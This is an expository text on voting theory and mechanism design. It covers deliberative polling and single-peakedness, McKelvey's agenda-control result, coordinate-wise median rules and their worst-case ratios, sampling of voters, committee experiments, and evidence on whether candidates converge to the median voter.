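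List and colleagues measured S, the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked on a single order. S has a minimum well above zero. With three options, a ranking fits an order unless it puts the middle option last. At least one of the three options comes last for no more than a third of the voters, so putting that option in the middle gives an S of at least 2/3. With four options the minimum is 1/3, and with five it is 2/15. (Ties can push S slightly lower.)

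| Issue | Options | S before | S after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing property tax between towns, New Haven | 4 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Electricity policies, Texas (average of six polls) | 4 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Goals for electricity policy, Texas (average of three polls) | 4 or 5 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Flights at the local airport, New Haven | 3 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Head of state, Australia | 3 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Future of the monarchy, Britain | 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

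S rose by an average of 0.10. It rose by 0.13 on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, and by about zero on the other three, which people had already debated. The largest rise was on tax sharing, where the options run naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing.

On average, participants' first choices were slightly more divided after the weekend, so people did not simply come to agree with each other. Learning seems to have mattered more. S rose by 0.15 among participants who did well on a knowledge test at the end, and by 0.05 among the rest. In an experiment in New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed tax sharing first. In both halves, S on tax sharing rose largely or entirely around the time they discussed it.

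These results support using a deliberating sample when a question is new to the public. But the Condorcet winner changed on eight of the thirteen issues. On tax sharing, for example, it moved from state incentives to voluntary agreements between towns. The median of a sample that has deliberated therefore estimates what the population would want after a similar weekend of deliberation, which can differ from what it wants now. The error formulas for random samples still apply, but to this hypothetical population.

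Some critics doubt that discussion can produce a shared line in general, because people would first have to agree on what the question is about, and people with different values may not. The Texas goals (cost, the environment and reliability), for example, have no obvious order, and S was still only 0.42 after the discussions.

### Two dimensions and no majority winner

Suppose three trustees must set the weekly hours of a library and a swimming pool. Omar wants 20 hours for the library and 30 for the pool, Priya wants 60 and 30, and Lena wants 40 and 40. We can plot each pair as a point on a plane, and each trustee prefers points nearer their own.

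Every proposal loses a majority vote to some other point. The three peaks form a triangle, and no point lies on all three of its sides. If a proposal is off the side between Omar and Lena, for example, the nearest point on that side is closer to both their peaks, so they outvote Priya. The same holds for the other two sides.

A chair can use this to lead the trustees to almost any combination of hours. The table starts at 40 library hours and 30 pool hours, and each new proposal beats the one above it by two votes to one.

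| Library hours, pool hours | Distance from Omar | Distance from Priya | Distance from Lena | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | (starting point) |
| 32, 45 | 19.2 | 31.8 | 9.4 | Omar and Lena |
| 32, 16 | 18.4 | 31.3 | 25.3 | Omar and Priya |
| 54, 60 | 45.3 | 30.6 | 24.4 | Priya and Lena |

After three votes, all three trustees are worse off than at the start. For each vote, the chair reflects the current proposal across a side of the triangle, which leaves its distance from two of the trustees unchanged, and then moves it slightly towards them. Repeating this takes the outcome as far away as the chair likes.

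In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in general that if voters prefer nearer points and every point loses a majority vote to some other point, a sequence of two-way majority votes can lead from any point to any other. His theorem assumes that people vote honestly at every step, but trustees who saw where the agenda was heading could reject the first change.

Requiring more than a simple majority can restore stability. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no proposal can beat the average voter's favourite if a change needs 64% of the vote. A uniform population in a convex region, such as a disc or a triangle, shows where a number like 64% comes from.

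1. The voters who prefer a rival to the average peak all live on the rival's side of a line halfway between the two points.
2. That side is smaller than the rival's side of a parallel line through the average peak.
3. In a plane, a line through the average peak of such a region never has more than 5/9 of the population on one side. In d dimensions the limit is 1 − (d/(d + 1))ᵈ, which is 1/2 on a line and rises towards 63.2% as d grows.

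The population must be spread fairly smoothly, without separate camps. The three trustees are too few to meet this condition, and any proposal inside their triangle, including the average of their peaks, can lose with 67% voting against it. A large random sample from a smooth population comes much closer to meeting the condition, because the sample's share on each side of any line is close to the population's. However, a 64% rule also protects a bad status quo that 60% of people would like to change.

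### Taking the median on each axis

The trustees could instead vote on the two buildings separately. Whatever the pool's hours are, each trustee prefers library hours nearer their own figure, so both votes take place on a line. The medians are 40 hours for the library and 30 for the pool. As with a single median, no trustee can gain by misreporting.

This outcome isn't a Condorcet winner, since the table starts with a majority voting to move away from it. It also depends on how the trustees divide up the question. If they vote separately on the total number of hours and on how many more hours the library gets than the pool, the medians are 80 and 0, which gives each building 40 hours. The trustees' distances from that outcome add up to 44.7, the lowest possible total, compared with 50 when they vote on each building separately.

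A gap of this size is the worst possible for three people. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, prove that, for an odd number n of voters in a plane, the worst-case cost ratio is

√2 · √(n² + 1)/(n + 1).

This is 1.12 for three voters, 1.30 for eleven, and close to √2, or 1.41, for a large population. They also prove that no other anonymous, strategyproof rule without randomness has a lower worst case. The last step of their proof compares a rule with its mirror images. Suppose a rule picks the 40th percentile from west to east and the 70th from south to north. Reflecting the map gives three more rules, which pick the 60th percentile instead of the 40th, the 30th instead of the 70th, or both. All four rules have the same worst case, and the point with the median on each axis always lies inside the rectangle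 whose corners are their four outcomes. Total distance is convex, so it is never higher at that point than at the worst corner.

Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, extends this optimality result to any number of dimensions and any population of at least three. The cost ratio is at most √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, whatever the number of dimensions. Anonymity matters in small groups. With four voters in three dimensions, counting one particular person's report twice lowers the worst-case ratio to 1.41, from at least 1.49 with the ordinary median on each axis. Jia proves that this advantage disappears as the population grows.

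Choosing the direction of the axes at random helps on average and keeps the rule strategyproof. Song (2026), in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median*, reports that the worst-case expected ratio for total distance in a plane is then 4/π, or about 1.27. Song's own result is that the ratio rises as the planner gives more weight to long distances, and returns to 1.41 when the planner cares about the root mean square distance.

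### Sampling with more than one dimension

Anagnostides and colleagues showed that the sampling guarantee for a line holds unchanged when a person's loss is the sum of the distances on each axis. In a plane, straight-line distance is never more than this sum, and the sum is never more than √2 times the straight-line distance. So if sampling raises the summed distance by at most a share ε, the expected straight-line total is at most √2(1 + ε) times the minimum, or about 1.47 times with 101 voters.

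A sample can choose a better location than the whole population. Suppose half of a large town wants a clinic one mile east of the main square, half wants it one mile north, and one resident wants it in the square. If everyone votes, the median on each axis puts the clinic in the square, a mile from everybody else's preferred site. A sample with an odd number of voters that misses this resident chooses the eastern or the northern site, and the average distance is 0.71 miles, the lowest possible.

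Anagnostides and colleagues found that sampling can fail on a road network that branches like a tree. Their example is a star, with one home at the hub and each of the others at the end of its own road, all of equal length. Building at the hub gives the lowest total distance, and building at any other home almost doubles it. A random sample of half the homes misses the hub half the time, so the best site may not be among those the sampled residents report.

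This failure happens only when the organisers have no map. With one, they can choose the point that is on the same side of every stretch of road as most of the sample, just as the median is on the majority's side of every cut point on a line. Three sampled homes at the ends of different roads are then enough to identify the hub. The formula for the expected excess cost on a line also applies, with stretches of road in place of cut points, so the worst-case ratio for a given sample size is the same.

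### Committees in the laboratory

In the closest experiment on a line, by Louis and colleagues, groups using the median ended up close to their true median peak. The rule picked the middle report automatically, so the experiment tested whether people report honestly, not whether a committee finds the median through motions and votes.

In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott had committees of five choose a point on a two-dimensional board. Each member had a different peak and received less cash the farther the outcome was from it. Members proposed changes, discussed them and voted by majority. In some committees, four members' peaks balanced around the fifth's, which made the fifth member's peak a Condorcet winner.

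The outcomes clustered close to the Condorcet winner when payments were high and were more scattered when payments were low. Fiorina and Plott then arranged the peaks so that no Condorcet winner existed, and the outcomes still fell within a fairly small region. McKelvey's theorem describes what a determined chair could do with honest voters, but free discussion among five people did not spread the outcomes over the whole board. The theory of majority voting does not explain why the outcomes stayed close together.

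### Two candidates on a line

Black's theorem identifies which motion would win a vote, but it doesn't predict whether anyone will propose that motion. A separate model, Hotelling–Downs, predicts what candidates will propose. Harold Hotelling described it in 1929 using two shops on a street, and Anthony Downs developed it for political parties in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957).

Suppose voters' peaks are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone votes for the nearer of two candidates. If the candidates stand at 40 and 70, the one at 40 wins the election with the votes of everyone below the midpoint, 55. The candidate at 70 can then move to 41 and win everyone above 40.5. Each can keep overtaking the other until both stand at 50, the median, where neither can gain by moving.

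Besides single-peaked preferences, the Hotelling–Downs model assumes that everyone votes and that there are exactly two candidates, who care only about winning, know where the median is and can commit to a position. If real candidates stand far apart, that contradicts the model, but it doesn't contradict Black's theorem, because the median position was never on the ballot.

If voters' peaks are uniform from 0 to 1 and the candidates stand at 0.3 and 0.7 instead of at the median, the average distance from the peaks to the winner's position is 16% above the minimum. If a panel of five random voters could choose any point on the line, this distance would be 14% above the minimum on average.

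### What legislators do

Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, tested convergence in the US House of Representatives from 1946 to 1995. They measured each member's position with a score from 0 to 100, based on how often the member voted with Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. They then compared districts that a Democrat had barely won with districts that a Democrat had barely lost, assuming that chance decided such close races.

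Democrats scored about 48 points higher than Republicans in these districts. If both parties had moved to the median, the winner's party would have made little difference to the score.

Candidates might still move part of the way, which Lee and colleagues tested using the next election. Barely winning a seat raised a party's chance of winning it the next time by 48 percentage points. If candidates respond to the other side's strength, this advantage should let Democrats run further left in districts they barely won, and force Republicans there left as well. Two years later, the score was 21 points higher in these districts than in those the Democrats had barely lost. The greater chance of having a Democrat in the seat, multiplied by the 48-point gap between the parties' scores, accounts for about 23 points (0.48 × 48), so there is no sign that candidates moved towards the stronger side. Voters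 had little influence on the positions they chose between.

One weakness of the method is that chance alone may not decide close races. Devin Caughey and Jasjeet Sekhon found in 2011 that the narrow winners of House races already had more money and experience than the narrow losers, and were more often incumbents. Votes in Congress also depend on which bills the leaders bring forward. The score doesn't place voters on the same scale as members of Congress, so a gap of 48 points doesn't measure how far either party is from a district's median voter.

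Gerber and Lewis (2004), in *Beyond the Median*, used individual ballots from Los Angeles County, each of which recorded one voter's choices in many contests, to estimate where the voters in each district stood and how widely their views were spread. Legislators followed the median voter more closely in districts where voters had similar views than in districts where views varied more.

### Why candidates stay apart

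Candidates may be unable to make binding promises. A politician who cares about policy has a reason to drop a moderate promise after winning, and voters who expect this will ignore the promise. Voters can then only choose between two people with known views, which fits the findings of Lee and colleagues well.

Candidates may also be unsure where the median is. If they knew exactly, even candidates who care about policy would have to converge on it, because the one further away would be certain to lose. When they don't know, a candidate who stands a little to one side is only slightly less likely to win, and gets a policy they prefer if they do.

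Primary elections also pull candidates away from the median, because a nominee must first win over the party's own voters. Andrew Hall, in *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?* (2015), compared close House primaries between a moderate and a more extreme candidate. When the extreme candidate won the primary, the party's share of the general election vote was 9 to 13 percentage points lower, and its chance of winning the seat fell by 35 to 54 percentage points. So voters punish distance from the median, as the Hotelling–Downs model assumes. The parties diverge because they sometimes nominate such candidates anyway, and because an extreme nominee still has some chance of winning.

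Candidates can also have reason to stay apart if people don't vote when both candidates are far from them, because moving to the centre then risks losing votes at the edges.

Direct votes on budgets avoid these problems but can still miss the median if one body writes the proposal. Suppose the median voter wants a school budget of 50 and the budget drops to 30 if the vote fails. With symmetric preferences, a school board that wants to spend as much as possible can propose just under 70 and win. With a lower fallback, it could propose more. In *Median Voters or Budget Maximizers* (1982), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal found that the results of Oregon school referendums fitted a board with this power better than they fitted the median voter's preferred budget. A random sample of any size would face the same problem if its members could vote only on a board's proposal, but not if they could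 amend the proposal or report their preferred budgets directly.
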